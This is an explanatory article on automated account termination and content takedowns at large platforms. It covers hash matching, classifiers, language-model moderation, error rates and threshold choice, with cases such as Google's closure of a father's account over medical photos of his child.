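# Automated Account Termination and Content Takedowns on Large Platforms

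## What platforms let software decide, and what a mistake costs

Automated enforcement is the use of software to apply a platform's rules by removing content or restricting accounts, with or without a person's involvement. In February 2021, a father in San Francisco lost his Google account after Google's software flagged photos of his toddler's genital infection as child sexual abuse material (CSAM). He had taken the photos so that a doctor could diagnose the infection, and his phone had backed them up to Google's servers. The police investigated him and found no crime, according to The New York Times' *A Dad Took Photos of His Naked Toddler for the Doctor* (2022), but Google kept the account closed.

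Every large platform that hosts other people's material uses some form of automated enforcement. Google uses it across email, cloud storage and YouTube, and Meta uses it on Facebook and Instagram. The rules cover spam, fraud, sexual content, violence and harassment, among other things. Penalties range from a takedown, which removes or blocks a single item, to termination, which permanently closes an account or channel (Meta calls this "disabling").

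### Five steps from upload to appeal

A case passes through detection, decision, action, notice and appeal. YouTube's process is fairly typical, and Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines Enforcement FAQs* describe it in some detail.

Detection begins as soon as a user tries to publish a video or post a comment. Software may use hash matching, which compares a short digital fingerprint of the upload with those of known banned material, or a classifier, a trained model that scores how likely the upload is to break a rule. Other users can also report a video.

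A flag alone has no effect on the uploader. YouTube then decides whether to act, and the process depends on the type of flag. User reports always go to a trained reviewer. Software flags generally do too, unless YouTube has "a high degree of certainty" that the content breaks the rules. YouTube automatically removes spam and re-uploads of videos it has already reviewed and rejected. Human review means that a person examines the material itself, not just a score, and can change the outcome before or after the penalty.

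YouTube may take a mild action, such as hiding a video from viewers under 18, switching off sharing and comments, or locking the video as private. It may also remove the video and record a strike, which counts towards heavier penalties. Severe abuse, or an account that exists only to break the rules, can lead straight to termination. YouTube then notifies the creator by email and offers an appeal, except where it removed the video on privacy grounds. A person reviews the appeal and upholds or reverses the decision.

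Google says people review all newly identified child sexual abuse material (CSAM) before the company acts on it. They may then examine the rest of the account. The user may receive a warning, lose access to some products or lose the whole account. Google reviews at most two appeals and closes any after that.

Platforms make two kinds of mistake. In a false positive, the platform treats an innocent item or account as breaking the rules, and in a false negative, it misses a real violation. These mistakes harm different people. The father in San Francisco suffered a false positive, while a false negative in the same system could leave an abused child unidentified. Platforms can usually reduce one kind by accepting more of the other. Human review does not eliminate either kind. The New York Times noted that a Google moderator would have reviewed the father's photographs before the company closed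 his account.

### Good judgement and the power to act

A system's decision authority, meaning what the platform allows it to do on its own, is easy to confuse with how well it judges. Both affect how much harm its mistakes do. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a classifier flags 100,000 posts for human review and 10% of the flags are wrong. If reviewers repeat the mistake in 2% of those 10,000 cases, 200 people wrongly lose a post. Now suppose a crude rule automatically closes any account that signs in from two countries within an hour. If it closes 10,000 accounts and is also wrong 10% of the time, 1,000 people wrongly lose their accounts. The rule made a tenth as many decisions at the same error rate but harmed five times as many people, each of them more seriously. Half of the classifier's flags would have to be wrong for 1,000 people to wrongly lose a post.

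On 28 November 2026, Google suspended the account of Noah Dunnagan, a software engineer, with a notice suggesting that a bot might have created it. The suspension shut him out of his email, photos and documents (El Khyat, 2026, *Google mistook a developer for a bot and locked him out*). Dunnagan had been trying to use Antigravity, Google's AI coding tool, and other developers began to wonder whether they could lose their accounts for using the company's AI products. Google said that the suspension had nothing to do with AI use and that its anti-hijacking systems had misfired. It called the suspension "a mistake on our part" (Sharma, 2026, *A Google account ban just went viral*).

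IANS's *Account disabling was mistake, not linked to Gemini and Antigravity* (2026) reports that Google likened these systems to a bank's fraud checks and said they rarely produce false positives. But a bank can hold just the payment it distrusts, while Google's system locked everything Dunnagan kept with the company. Google's policy for misuse of its AI products is narrower. Sharma reports that the company disables only the service in question, and only after a warning.

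Giving software broad authority can cause harm even when it detects violations correctly. Mark Russo, a mobile app developer, uploaded a widely used AI training dataset to Google Drive without knowing that it contained CSAM. Google suspended his accounts, and according to 404 Media's *A Developer Accidentally Found CSAM in AI Data*, he could not get back into them for months, even though his report to a child safety organisation led to the dataset's removal. Google identified the files correctly, but their presence could not establish whether Russo knew what was in them, so a more accurate detector would not have prevented the suspension.

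Platforms can also reduce harm by changing only what they allow software to do. Oberoi (2026), in *Your favorite YouTube channel could suddenly appear blank*, explains that YouTube is testing a process that gives certain channels facing termination over spam 30 days to fix or remove the offending videos, or to delete their whole library and keep their subscribers and their right to earn money. The test doesn't change how accurately YouTube detects spam, but it delays the closure of a channel after a mistaken judgement. Creators who have done nothing wrong might still have to delete legitimate work to save their channels.

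### Counting the harm

A simple formula brings these points together:

total harm = number of decisions × share that are wrong × severity of each × how long it lasts

YouTube terminated about 12 million channels in 2025. If 1% of those terminations were mistakes, YouTube wrongly closed 120,000 channels. The 1% is an assumption for illustration, not an estimate of YouTube's error rate. Creators would lose a total of 120,000 channel-days if YouTube reversed every wrongful closure after one day, and 21.6 million if it took 180 days, even though the software would be equally accurate in both cases.

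Real durations vary at least that much. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, wrote that Dunnagan's case was resolved about two days after it began. By then Elon Musk and the head of Epic Games had joined the public argument about it, so an unknown user may not get the same service. Russo waited months. The San Francisco father still had not regained his account when his story appeared, about a year and a half after he took the photographs.

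The harm from losing an account depends on how much a person relies on it, so a spammer with a hundred spare accounts loses little. The father also bought his mobile phone service from Google, so he lost his phone number along with his email address. Without either, he could not receive the security codes for his other online accounts, and he lost access to many of them.

The share of wrong decisions can also jump, because a software fault can affect everyone whose material passes through the system, whereas a tired reviewer makes mistakes one at a time. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) reports that a bug more than doubled the number of false positives very briefly in the last quarter of 2025.

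The formula multiplies averages, so its result is too low if the people with the most to lose also wait the longest. That seems likely for accusations of child abuse, which are the most serious and among the hardest to reverse. The formula also leaves out false negatives and the benefits of correct enforcement. It therefore can't be used to decide whether a platform should automate at all, but it is a reasonable way to compare two designs for the same job.

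### The scale of enforcement

The largest numbers come from Facebook, where Meta took action against 692 million fake accounts in the third quarter of 2025 and 1.1 billion in the fourth, according to its *Report March 2026* (2026). Meta still estimated that fake accounts made up about 5% of Facebook's daily active people in the fourth quarter, up from about 4%.

In December 2025, the animator Nani Josh complained that YouTube had terminated more than 12 million channels between January and September. His own channel was terminated during that period or soon after. *YouTube responds to AI concerns as 12 million channels terminated in 2025* (Glaze, 2025) reports that the company's support account accepted the number. More than 7 million of the terminations came between July and September, according to Clownfish TV's *YouTube Blames Southeast Asia Scammers for Purging Over 7 Million Accounts*,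 and YouTube attributed that quarter's terminations to a financial scam run from Southeast Asia.

YouTube added that it had closed 20.5 million channels in the last quarter of 2023, which makes the 2025 figures look low. According to Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes*, YouTube began counting each terminated channel only once, however many violations it had, in April 2025. Older totals may therefore include some channels more than once, so the comparison is rough.

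CSAM cases are far fewer, but the stakes are far higher. Google acted against 360,375 accounts in one reporting period, including some it restricted without closing, according to an edition of its transparency report from about early 2025. In the same period it sent 599,046 reports to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which passes them to police. Google had suspended about 270,000 accounts for CSAM in the first half of 2022, according to *How we detect, remove and report child sexual abuse material* (Jasper, 2022).

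### Why platforms automate

The most obvious reason platforms let software decide is volume. People post hundreds of billions of items on Facebook and Instagram every quarter. YouTube removed 1.25 billion comments in one quarter, according to an edition of Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement* current in early 2025. At ten seconds per comment, reviewing just the removed comments would take about 6,700 people working full time for the quarter.

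Much of that volume comes from people who also use automation. A single scammer can hold hundreds of YouTube channels, and in 2025 Meta took down 10.9 million accounts that it linked to scam centres in Southeast Asia and the Middle East. If a person had to review each account, an operation that can open thousands of them would overwhelm the reviewers.

Speed matters because removing a video does little good once it has been widely seen. In the same quarter, about 55% of the videos YouTube removed had no views, and about 80% had ten or fewer. CSAM is far more urgent because a new image may show a child who is still being abused.

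The work also harms the people who do it, and Google offers its CSAM reviewers counselling. Jasper wrote that about 90% of reported imagery matched already identified material. Once a person has judged an image, software can in principle use its fingerprint to recognise copies, so other reviewers don't have to look at them. But Jasper also wrote that Google's reviewers help to confirm matches, so fingerprints only partly reduce their exposure.

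None of this requires software to make the final decision, though the published figures often make that unclear. Automated detection accounted for 99.57% of the content that Google reported to NCMEC in the second half of 2025, according to Brooks (2026), in *Expanding our AI tools and partnerships to combat CSAM*. On YouTube, software was first to detect 96.5% of the videos removed in the quarter described above. Both percentages measure only detection, the first step, and not how often a person reviewed the content before the platform imposed a penalty.

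### Why the totals say little about personal accounts

Spam accounted for 87.2% of the 4.8 million channels that YouTube removed in that quarter. Many spam channels are disposable, and their owners expect to lose them. A low overall error rate can therefore hide a much higher one among channels that people have kept for years. For example, 12 million closures might include 11.76 million throwaway spam channels, all closed correctly, and 240,000 established channels, 60,000 of them closed by mistake. The error rate would be 0.5% overall but 25% for established channels.

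These figures are also invented, and the published ones cannot replace them because YouTube's report sorts closed channels by the rule they broke, not by their age or audience. Excluding the spam category would not solve this, because it can include channels with large audiences as well as scammers' channels. YouTube closed Nani Josh's channel, which had more than 650,000 subscribers, for spam. He denies that it contained any, but YouTube maintains that human reviewers terminated it correctly.

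## Matching uploads against known banned material

Hash matching finds copies of material that a person has already judged. It cannot detect new material, so companies also use classifiers and signals from account behaviour, according to *Understanding CSAM detection*, a 2026 guide from the Tech Coalition, an industry group.

### How a picture becomes a fingerprint

The simplest fingerprint is a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the exact contents of a file. Identical files always produce the same code, and different files almost never do. But changing a single pixel changes the whole code, so a copy that a website has resized or compressed no longer matches. A perceptual hash instead depends on how the picture looks, so similar pictures get similar codes.

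*Overview of Perceptual Hashing Technology* (2022), by the UK communications regulator Ofcom, gives a simple example. The software converts a photograph to greyscale, shrinks it, divides it into a five-by-five grid and averages the brightness within each square. A square brighter than the average of all the squares becomes a 1, and a darker one becomes a 0. The digits, read row by row, form a 25-digit hash that should change little when someone resizes the picture or saves it in another format.

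The platform stores the hashes of banned items in a database, or bank. When someone uploads a picture, the software computes its hash in the same way and counts the positions at which it differs from each stored hash, a number called the Hamming distance. The upload matches if this distance is no greater than a threshold the platform has chosen. With a threshold of 2, a hash that differs from a stored one at one position would match, but one that differs at six would not.

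The software compares whole pictures without identifying what is in them. In Ofcom's example, two very different photographs of the same hamburger should not match, while two very similar photographs of different hamburgers might.

### PhotoDNA, PDQ and video matching

Microsoft and Dartmouth College developed PhotoDNA in 2009 to find CSAM, and technology companies and police forces can license it. Microsoft has not disclosed the full method, but *Robustness and Collision-Resistance of PhotoDNA* (Steinebach, 2024) describes it from public information. In that description, the software shrinks a picture to 26 by 26 grey pixels, divides it into 36 overlapping squares and measures the changes in brightness in four directions within each square, which produces 144 numbers between 0 and 255. To compare two pictures, the software usually calculates the straight-line distance between their lists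 of numbers instead of counting differing digits.

Meta developed PDQ and released it free of charge in 2019. A PDQ hash has 256 binary digits, or bits. The software converts a picture into a 16-by-16 table of wave strengths, which describe its broad patterns of light and dark. Each bit records whether one of those strengths is above the median. The hashes of two unrelated pictures should differ in about 128 bits on average. PDQ's developers treat a difference of 30 or fewer bits as a confident match, according to *PDQ & TMK + PDQF* (Dalins, Wilson and Boudry, 2019).

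For video, Meta's TMK+PDQF samples 15 frames a second, describes each with a version of PDQ and combines the descriptions into averages that also reflect the frames' timing. It first compares one-kilobyte summaries of the videos and makes a fuller comparison only if these are similar enough. Google uses CSAI Match, which YouTube engineers developed in 2014, to find known CSAM videos. It also offers the tool to other organisations. Ofcom notes that YouTube's copyright system, Content ID, is widely assumed to rely on perceptual hashing too.

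### Who can add to a bank

A platform can build a hash bank from material it finds itself. At Google, specialists confirm new CSAM that a classifier has found, and Google then adds its hash to the set of known hashes. Google also shares millions of hashes with NCMEC, the US child protection centre, so a decision by one company's reviewers can affect uploads at another.

Outside bodies also supply hashes. NCMEC runs several sharing schemes, some from hotlines to platforms and others between platforms, according to Global Child Exploitation Policy's *Briefly*. One list contains material that NCMEC, the UK's Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection have tagged as CSAM. Childhood's *NCMEC Hash Sharing Platform* explains that companies can use the list for free and that it holds both cryptographic hashes and PhotoDNA signatures. The IWF verifies every hash it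 contributes. Technology companies run a separate database for terrorist material through the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT). The database held at least 320,000 hashes in 2022.

Many companies can search a typical shared bank, but only a few trusted organisations can edit its entries. StopNCII, a UK-run bank for intimate images that people fear others will share without consent, accepts hashes from any adult. People compute the hash on their own device and submit it without sending the picture to anyone. The operator therefore cannot inspect the picture before banking its hash, but participating platforms send matches to a moderator. This is sensible, since a platform that accepts unchecked entries has more reason to check each match.

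Sharing is also limited because companies use different video hash formats, and software cannot translate one into another. The Tech Coalition's *Building bridges between hash systems to combat CSAM* describes a project that the industry group began in 2022 with NCMEC, Meta and Google to solve this problem.

Outsiders can check very little of this. They generally cannot inspect a CSAM bank because possessing the images is illegal, and a hash alone does not reveal why someone added it. Banks of lawful material can also be hard to examine. The Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, could not establish whether Meta kept GIFCT's hashes in its own banks or separately, and raised the question in a comment to Meta's Oversight Board (CDT, 2022).

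### How often unrelated pictures match by chance

Suppose a platform uses 64-bit hashes, and the hashes of unrelated pictures behave like 64 tosses of a coin. If C(64,k) is the number of ways to choose k positions out of 64, the chance that two unrelated pictures differ in at most d bits is:

chance per pair = [C(64,0) + C(64,1) + … + C(64,d)] ÷ 2^64

With a threshold of 10, the sum in brackets is about 184 billion. Dividing it by the 18 billion billion possible hashes gives a chance of about 1 in 100 million that an innocent upload matches a given hash. The software compares every upload with every hash in the bank, so if the bank holds one million hashes, about 1% of innocent uploads will match at least one.

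| Differing bits allowed | Chance per pair | Chance per upload, bank of one million | False matches in a billion uploads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 100 million | 1% | about 10 million |
| 7 | 1 in 26 billion | 0.004% | about 38,000 |
| 4 | 1 in 27 trillion | 4 in 100 million | about 37 |

With a stricter threshold, the software misses more altered copies. As long as matches are rare, a bank with ten times as many entries produces roughly ten times as many false matches, so a threshold that suits one company's small bank may be too loose for a large shared one.

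Hashes used in practice are usually longer than 64 bits. If each of the 256 bits in a PDQ hash were an independent coin toss, the hashes of two unrelated pictures would differ by 30 bits or fewer about once in 10^38 comparisons.

### Why real pictures do worse

Many real pictures share a layout, so they are not random. McKeown and Buchanan (2022), in *Hamming Distributions of Popular Perceptual Hashing Techniques*, compared about 50 million pairs from a million Flickr photographs. On average, PDQ came close to the ideal, in which the hashes of unrelated pictures differ in half their bits. But the hashes of the closest pair differed in only about 10 of 256 bits. Those two photographs may have been near-duplicates, since the researchers had removed only exact copies. Some shorter hashes did far worse, and one, Wavehash, gave 5,527 photographs the same value.

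*MONET* (2026), which describes a large image dataset, reports that a 64-bit hash used to find duplicates gave some unrelated pictures hashes that differed by a single bit. Some of these pictures were patterns of horizontal stripes, and others showed a small object on a plain background, such as a bee, a bird or a coffee mug. PDQ's software calculates a quality score partly to identify pictures with too little detail for a reliable match.

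These coincidences make the table far too optimistic for real pictures. In tests reported in *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance* (2026), 64-bit hashes produced more than one false match per 100 million pairs, even when the hashes had to be identical. The table's strictest row assumes a rate about 270,000 times lower than one per 100 million.

PhotoDNA is also probably less accurate than its reputation suggests. Steinebach traces a widely repeated false positive rate of less than 1 in 1 trillion to an NCMEC study and suspects that it rests partly on mathematical assumptions. He tested 2,000 photographs of cheerleaders in similar poses. At a fairly loose threshold, 0.3% of them matched another photograph in the set, while stricter thresholds produced no matches. In a larger and more varied collection, the closest pair was a colour and a black-and-white version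 of one photograph, and the next closest pair seemed to come from a single series. PhotoDNA therefore seems more likely to confuse a banned image with another frame from the same shoot than with an unrelated photograph. Someone would have to look at that frame to tell whether it was equally illegal or entirely innocent.

The harm from a false match depends on what the platform lets the software do next. Between May and July 2026, the chat platform Discord wrongly banned more than 8,000 accounts, according to OECD's *Discord AI Moderation Bug Wrongfully Bans Over 8,000 Users* (2026). About 200 of the users had posted grid-like pictures, such as chessboards, and about 8,000 had posted other harmless images (*Discord accidentally banned over 8,000 people for posting grids*). Discord acknowledged that matching by similarity can produce false positives and said that its employees review flagged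 content before acting on it. Windows Central reports that the software should only have paused uploads during the review, but a bug made it ban the accounts instead.

### A correct match to a harmless cartoon

Longer hashes and stricter thresholds cannot prevent a wrongful removal when a post correctly matches an image that should not be in the bank. In September 2020, during widespread protests in Colombia after a police killing, a Facebook user posted a cartoon that parodied the national police crest by showing three uniformed figures beating a person on the ground. Meta's software removed it 16 months later, which was possible because the company can set a bank to scan old posts as well as new uploads.

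The Oversight Board, which hears appeals against Meta's moderation decisions, examined one mistaken match in *Colombian police cartoon* (2022). A reviewer had wrongly added the cartoon to a bank meant for content linked to criminal organisations, and the software then removed identical copies across the platform. Meta told the Board that two reviewers had to agree before an image entered this kind of bank, so either both made the same mistake or the safeguard did not operate as described.

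Of the 215 users who appealed, 210 (98%) won. Each successful appeal overturned one removal but left the cartoon in the bank. The user whose case reached the Board had lost an appeal because Meta decided that the cartoon broke a different rule, the one against inciting violence. Meta later conceded that both the removal and the appeal decision were wrong.

The removals and successful appeals had triggered an engineering alert at Meta around the time the user lost the post. A month later, when the Board raised the case, Meta still had not reviewed the entry. It then restored the remaining posts and reversed the strikes and account restrictions that came with the removals. Meta barred the Board from publishing the total number of removals, so the public cannot tell how many people lost a post and never appealed.

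### Why one bad entry spreads, and what stops it

Suppose 10,000 people post the same harmless image, and a reviewer misjudges such images 2% of the time. If the reviewer judged each copy separately and the mistakes were independent, about 200 people would lose their posts. If the reviewer judges the image once for a bank, there is a 98% chance that nobody loses a post and a 2% chance that all 10,000 people do. The average is 200 in both cases, but the bank concentrates the wrongful removals in a few images. A platform with a low average error rate can therefore still remove thousands of copies of a single political cartoon by mistake.

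The same mechanism is valuable when an image belongs in the bank. After the Board took up a case about an explicit AI-generated image of an Indian public figure, Meta banked the image so its software could find and remove copies, according to Global Freedom of Expression's *Explicit AI Images of Female Public Figures* (2024). Without a bank, she or someone else might have to report every repost.

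Requiring two people to approve each entry reduces the risk of adding a wrong one. If each is wrong 2% of the time and their mistakes are independent, both will be wrong in 4 cases in 10,000. But two reviewers with the same training may misread a foreign police crest in the same way, so the benefit is probably smaller.

Appeals provide a second chance to catch the mistake, and because the copies are the same image, a handful of successful appeals is strong evidence about all of them. The Board asked Meta to reassess any banked item with high rates of appeal and of successful appeal, and to limit how long it could take to remove a wrong entry. In Meta's *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon*, last updated in June 2023, the company agreed to the reassessments in part and said that time limits would differ between banks. For some established banks, Meta already identified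 items with high appeal rates within 48 hours. It also expected more teams to adopt an "appeals circuit breaker", which pauses enforcement after a small number of successful appeals, provided they make up a reasonable share of the total. This would have suited the cartoon case well, because the existing alert depended on someone acting on it, and a circuit breaker stops the removals before anyone reviews the item.

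Neither tool works if few people appeal, which is likely when an image has few copies or the accusation is shameful. An audit can find mistaken entries that draw few appeals. In 2023 NCMEC hired the outsourcing company Concentrix to check its CSAM list, and moderators reviewed each of 538,922 images and videos twice. Concentrix (2024) reported 59 exceptions, about one in 9,000, including 50 items that did not meet the US legal definition. NCMEC removed all 59 in less than five business days. This is good evidence that a carefully run bank can be very accurate. But the rate is per entry, not per affected user, so one widely shared mistake could still affect many people.

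Deleting a wrong entry prevents further matches but does not undo the effects of earlier ones. Meta can also place the image in an "ignore" bank, which protects it from future removal. To undo those earlier effects, a platform has to trace every penalty the entry caused and reverse it automatically, including for people who never appealed. If other companies have copied the hash, they need the correction too.

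The Board also asked Meta to publish, for each content policy, how often it had banked harmless material by mistake. Meta declined, arguing that the figures would be misleading because a later step in enforcement may correct an earlier error. This argument is fair for banks whose matches go to a reviewer before any penalty. It is much weaker for banks that remove posts automatically, because in the cartoon case the later step was the appeal, and the cartoon stayed in the bank even after 210 appeals succeeded.

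## Classifying new material and choosing when to act

The San Francisco father had just taken his photographs, so no hash bank could have contained them. For new material, platforms rely on classifiers and must decide what score is high enough for the software to act.

### How a classifier learns

Developers start with a large set of items that people have labelled as violating or innocent. The classifier converts each item into numbers and combines them, using adjustable weights, into a score between 0 and 1. The weights are arbitrary at first, so the scores are useless. The training software compares the scores with the labels, shifts the weights slightly to reduce the difference, and repeats this many times, until most violating examples score near 1 and most innocent ones near 0. Developers then test the classifier on labelled items kept out of training. A classifier reproduces its labellers'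 habits, so if they tended to mark a dialect as abusive, it will too.

A high score means that an item resembles past violations, but it is not necessarily the probability that the item breaks a rule. A classifier is calibrated if its scores match the actual rate of violations, so that about 800 of every 1,000 posts scoring 0.8 break the rule. If only 500 do, the classifier may still rank posts in the right order, but a platform that reads 0.8 as "80% likely" and removes all 1,000 will take down 500 innocent posts when it expected about 200. Developers can correct this by checking how often posts at each score broke the rule and adjusting the scores to match.

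### What a nudity classifier missed

In October 2020, an Instagram user in Brazil posted a picture for Pink October, a breast cancer awareness campaign. It contained eight photographs of symptoms, five of them with visible nipples. A classifier trained to find nudity removed the post without human involvement, according to the Oversight Board's *Breast cancer symptoms and nudity*. Facebook's rules allowed nudity for breast cancer awareness, but the software failed to recognise the words "Breast Cancer", which appeared in Portuguese at the top of the picture.

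The classifier correctly detected nudity in the picture, but the rule also depended on why the user had posted it, and the software missed the evidence of that. A higher threshold would probably not have prevented the post's removal, because the nudity was obvious.

The user appealed, but Facebook restored the post only in early December, after the Board had taken the case and the campaign was over. Facebook argued that there was nothing left to decide, but the Board found that restoring the post could not undo its absence for the whole campaign. The Board added that inaccurate software probably harms women more than men here, because Facebook's rules treat male and female nipples differently.

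Meta improved how it detected text in Instagram pictures in July 2021. Over 30 days in early 2023, the change sent human reviewers 2,500 posts that the software would previously have removed, according to Meta's *Enabling Users to Raise Awareness for Breast Cancer* (2025). Those posts may have looked just as much like nudity as before, but with the text as an additional signal, Meta no longer let the software remove them automatically.

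### Combining scores with other signals

Platforms often combine a content score with other signals, such as an account's age, its device and how fast it posts. A rule engine is software that assigns an action to each combination. One rule might block a link with a spam score above 0.9 if the account is less than a day old and has posted the link 50 times in an hour. Another might send the same link to a reviewer if the account is ten years old. Staff can change these rules quickly, without retraining a classifier, which is useful during a spam attack.

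Signals that look harmless separately can be strong evidence together. Meta (2026) describes an account takeover that its AI prevented by combining a sign-in from a new location, a password change and edits to the profile. Suppose 1 in 100 of the sessions that a platform checks is a hijacking, so the odds of a hijacking are 1 to 99. If a new location is 20 times as common in hijackings as in innocent sessions, a password change 10 times and profile edits 5 times, the odds for a session with all three are 1,000 to 99, or a probability of about 91%.

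These numbers are invented, and multiplying them is valid only if the signals are independent. Someone who moves abroad and buys a new phone may trigger all three signals in one afternoon. If innocent people trigger all three ten times as often as independence would predict, the probability drops to about 50%.

### Language models that read the policy

Developers have to retrain a conventional classifier when a rule changes. A large language model can instead classify a post using the platform's written policy, which is included in the prompt. As Neumann, Turk and colleagues (2026) explain in *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT*, this approach, known as "policy-as-prompt", lets a platform change its moderation by editing a sentence. But they warn that the model may not follow the policy, because the company that built it may have given it conflicting instructions that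 take priority, and users can write posts that manipulate the model.

Some models also produce a score. ShieldGemma, a Google moderation model, calculates one from the probability that it would answer "Yes" when asked whether a post breaks the policy, according to *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026).

*Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the more realistic recent tests, using posts and rules from the social network Bluesky. The researchers labelled 4,000 posts by hand and compared their labels with the decisions of several models and of Bluesky's own moderation service. Of 1,000 posts chosen at random, 27 broke the rules. Google's Gemini 3.5 found about two-thirds of these, and just over half of the posts it flagged were violations. Bluesky's service found only about one in eight, although everything it flagged was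 a violation. These rates are rough because there were so few violations, and the researchers were not professional moderators.

The models flagged far too much when they received only short definitions of the banned categories. Adding specific rules and exceptions roughly halved the number of flags. Safety training did not help. Llama Guard 4, which Meta trained to check chatbot conversations against a fixed list of harms, flagged 15% of the posts from verified organisations such as news outlets and universities, although none of those posts broke the rules. When given Bluesky's policy instead of its own, it still flagged about 4%, twice as many as the general-purpose model it was built from.

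Cost limits how widely platforms can use the best models. Running Gemini 3.5 with written instructions on all 4,000 posts cost $26 to $49, or roughly $10 million per billion posts. Platforms therefore have good reason to run a cheap classifier on every post and a language model only on the posts the classifier flags.

### Consistency, context and language

Two models that anyone can download, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5, usually gave the Bluesky posts the same label. When they disagreed, they tended to cite different parts of the policy. On some crude posts, for instance, Gemma relied on the definition of rudeness and Qwen on an exception to it. Two of the researchers judged which model was right in these cases and often disagreed with each other. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026) cites audits in which different systems gave identical content different labels, especially when it concerned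 particular social identities. Whether a post stays up can therefore depend on which model a platform uses.

Agreement between models is weaker evidence than it seems. *LLM-C3MOD* (2025) reports a test on Korean posts in which three language models agreed unanimously on 143 posts and were wrong about 31 of them, or 22%. If each model had been wrong 20% of the time and their mistakes had been independent, fewer than 2% of the unanimous classifications would have been wrong. A platform that uses three models instead of one may gain much less protection against errors than it expects.

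High overall accuracy can also hide serious failures. In *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation*, Zhang, Peng and Loftin (2026) asked four models separate questions about a text's wording, its author's intent and whether it gave usable instructions for causing harm. The models tended to flag jokes and quotations for their wording and to miss hostility that the author only implied. Most comments in one online dataset were harmless, so Gemini 2.5 Pro could be 92% accurate about intent while finding only a quarter of the hostile ones. The researchers derived the correct answers from another language model's ratings, which they checked against human judgements on a sample, so the exact figures are less certain than the pattern.

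Reclaimed slurs are particularly difficult to classify because members of a group may use a word affectionately that others use to insult them. Chance and Chang tested eight language-model systems on 300 posts labelled by members of the affected communities. The systems' agreement with those labels was close to chance, and lowest for language reclaimed by Black communities. Adding definitions to the instructions improved some systems' decisions but changed their explanations more. When the researchers told ShieldGemma that reclaimed slurs were allowed, its scores fell for affectionate and hostile posts alike, which had much the same effect as raising its threshold. The audit used older models, such as GPT-4o. Newer ones may do better, but the text of a post often does not contain enough information for any model to tell who wrote it.

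Results also vary between languages. *SEAHateCheck* (Ng, Kumaresan and colleagues, 2026) tested models in Indonesian, Tagalog, Thai and Vietnamese. Accuracy was lowest in Tagalog. Models had the most difficulty with slang, and they also did poorly on posts that quoted hate speech to oppose it. *From Specialization to Generalization* (2026) found that a model trained on English examples recognised harmless text in other languages almost perfectly but did poorly on slurs, which rarely translate. According to *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), most safety tests leave out text that mixes languages, although many people write that way every day. Meta says its newer systems work in languages spoken by 98% of people online, whereas its earlier ones covered about 80 languages. Those figures describe coverage, and accuracy could still differ widely between languages.

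A platform cannot solve this by asking a model how sure it is. *LLM Performance Predictors* (Bachar, Levi and colleagues, 2026) reports that past studies found such stated confidence poorly calibrated and sensitive to the wording of the question. In the paper's own experiments, models became overconfident when asked to reason step by step. A second, simpler model worked better. It was trained to predict the language model's mistakes, partly from the probabilities behind the language model's answers.

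### Why rare violations produce false alarms

When violations are very rare, even an accurate classifier can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose people upload a billion photographs, 1,000 of which are abusive, and the classifier finds 900 of those. Its precision, the share of flags that are correct, depends mainly on how often it flags innocent photographs:

| False positive rate | Abusive photographs flagged | Innocent photographs flagged | Precision |
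|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 900 | about 10,000 | about 8% |
| 1 in 10 million | 900 | about 100 | 90% |

In the first row, the classifier wrongly flags only one innocent photograph in 100,000, but about 11 of every 12 flags are false. The second row is optimistic, because a platform that reduced false flags simply by raising the threshold would also miss some of the 900.

Test results can hide this problem. *Lost in Moderation* (2025), an audit of five commercial moderation services, used datasets balanced between toxic and harmless speech. That is sensible for comparing services, but on a live platform the same score can correspond to a very different probability that a post is toxic. Suppose a classifier is calibrated on a balanced dataset, so that a post scoring 0.8 has an 80% chance of being toxic (odds of 4 to 1). If only 1% of live posts are toxic, a post with that score has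 about a 4% chance of being toxic (odds of 4 to 99).

The Bluesky test shows the effect on real posts. Among random posts, 2.7% broke the rules, and Gemini 3.5's precision was 55%. Among posts that Bluesky had already labelled, 84% broke the rules, and the model's precision was 88%. However, these figures imply that it wrongly flagged about two-thirds of the innocent labelled posts, compared with about 1.5% of the innocent random posts. Innocent posts that Bluesky had labelled are probably harder to judge, but there were too few of them to lower the precision much.

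### From one photograph to a whole account

People keep thousands of photographs, and each one is another chance of a false flag. If f is the false positive rate and n is the number of innocent photographs in a library, and if errors are independent, then:

chance of at least one false flag = 1 − (1 − f)^n

A library of 20,000 innocent photographs has about a 0.2% chance of at least one false flag at the stricter rate of 1 in 10 million, and about an 18% chance at 1 in 100,000.

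Precision can also be much lower for accounts than for photographs. A billion photographs would fill 50,000 such libraries, so the 100 or so false flags at the stricter rate would fall on about 100 different innocent people. Offenders often have more than one abusive image. If the 900 correct flags came from 90 people with ten images each, only 90 of the 190 flagged accounts would belong to offenders, which is less than half, even though 90% of the flagged photographs would be abusive.

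Real errors are unlikely to be independent. A parent who photographs a rash for a doctor may take several similar pictures, and a classifier that misjudges one will probably misjudge the others. If the 100 false flags fell on 20 people, with five each, fewer innocent people would face an accusation, but each would look guiltier.

This matters if a platform tries to protect users by requiring two flags before closing an account. An innocent library would have only about a 1 in 500,000 chance of two false flags if errors were independent, but if they were clustered, the requirement would not protect any of the 20.

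### Choosing the threshold

A platform can derive a threshold from the harm that each kind of mistake causes. Let p be the probability that an item or account breaks the rule. If the platform acts, it has a 1 − p chance of harming someone innocent. If it does nothing, it has a p chance of missing a violation. Acting does less expected harm when:

p × C(missed violation) > (1 − p) × C(wrongful action)

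Here C is the cost of each mistake. Rearranging this gives the threshold:

p > C(wrongful action) ÷ [C(wrongful action) + C(missed violation)]

Suppose that wrongly hiding a post does 1 unit of harm and leaving a harmful one visible does 4. The platform should hide a post when p, the probability that it is harmful, exceeds 1 ÷ (1 + 4), or 0.2. If wrongly closing an account does 99 units of harm and failing to close one that should be closed does 1, the threshold for closure is 99 ÷ (99 + 1), or 0.99.

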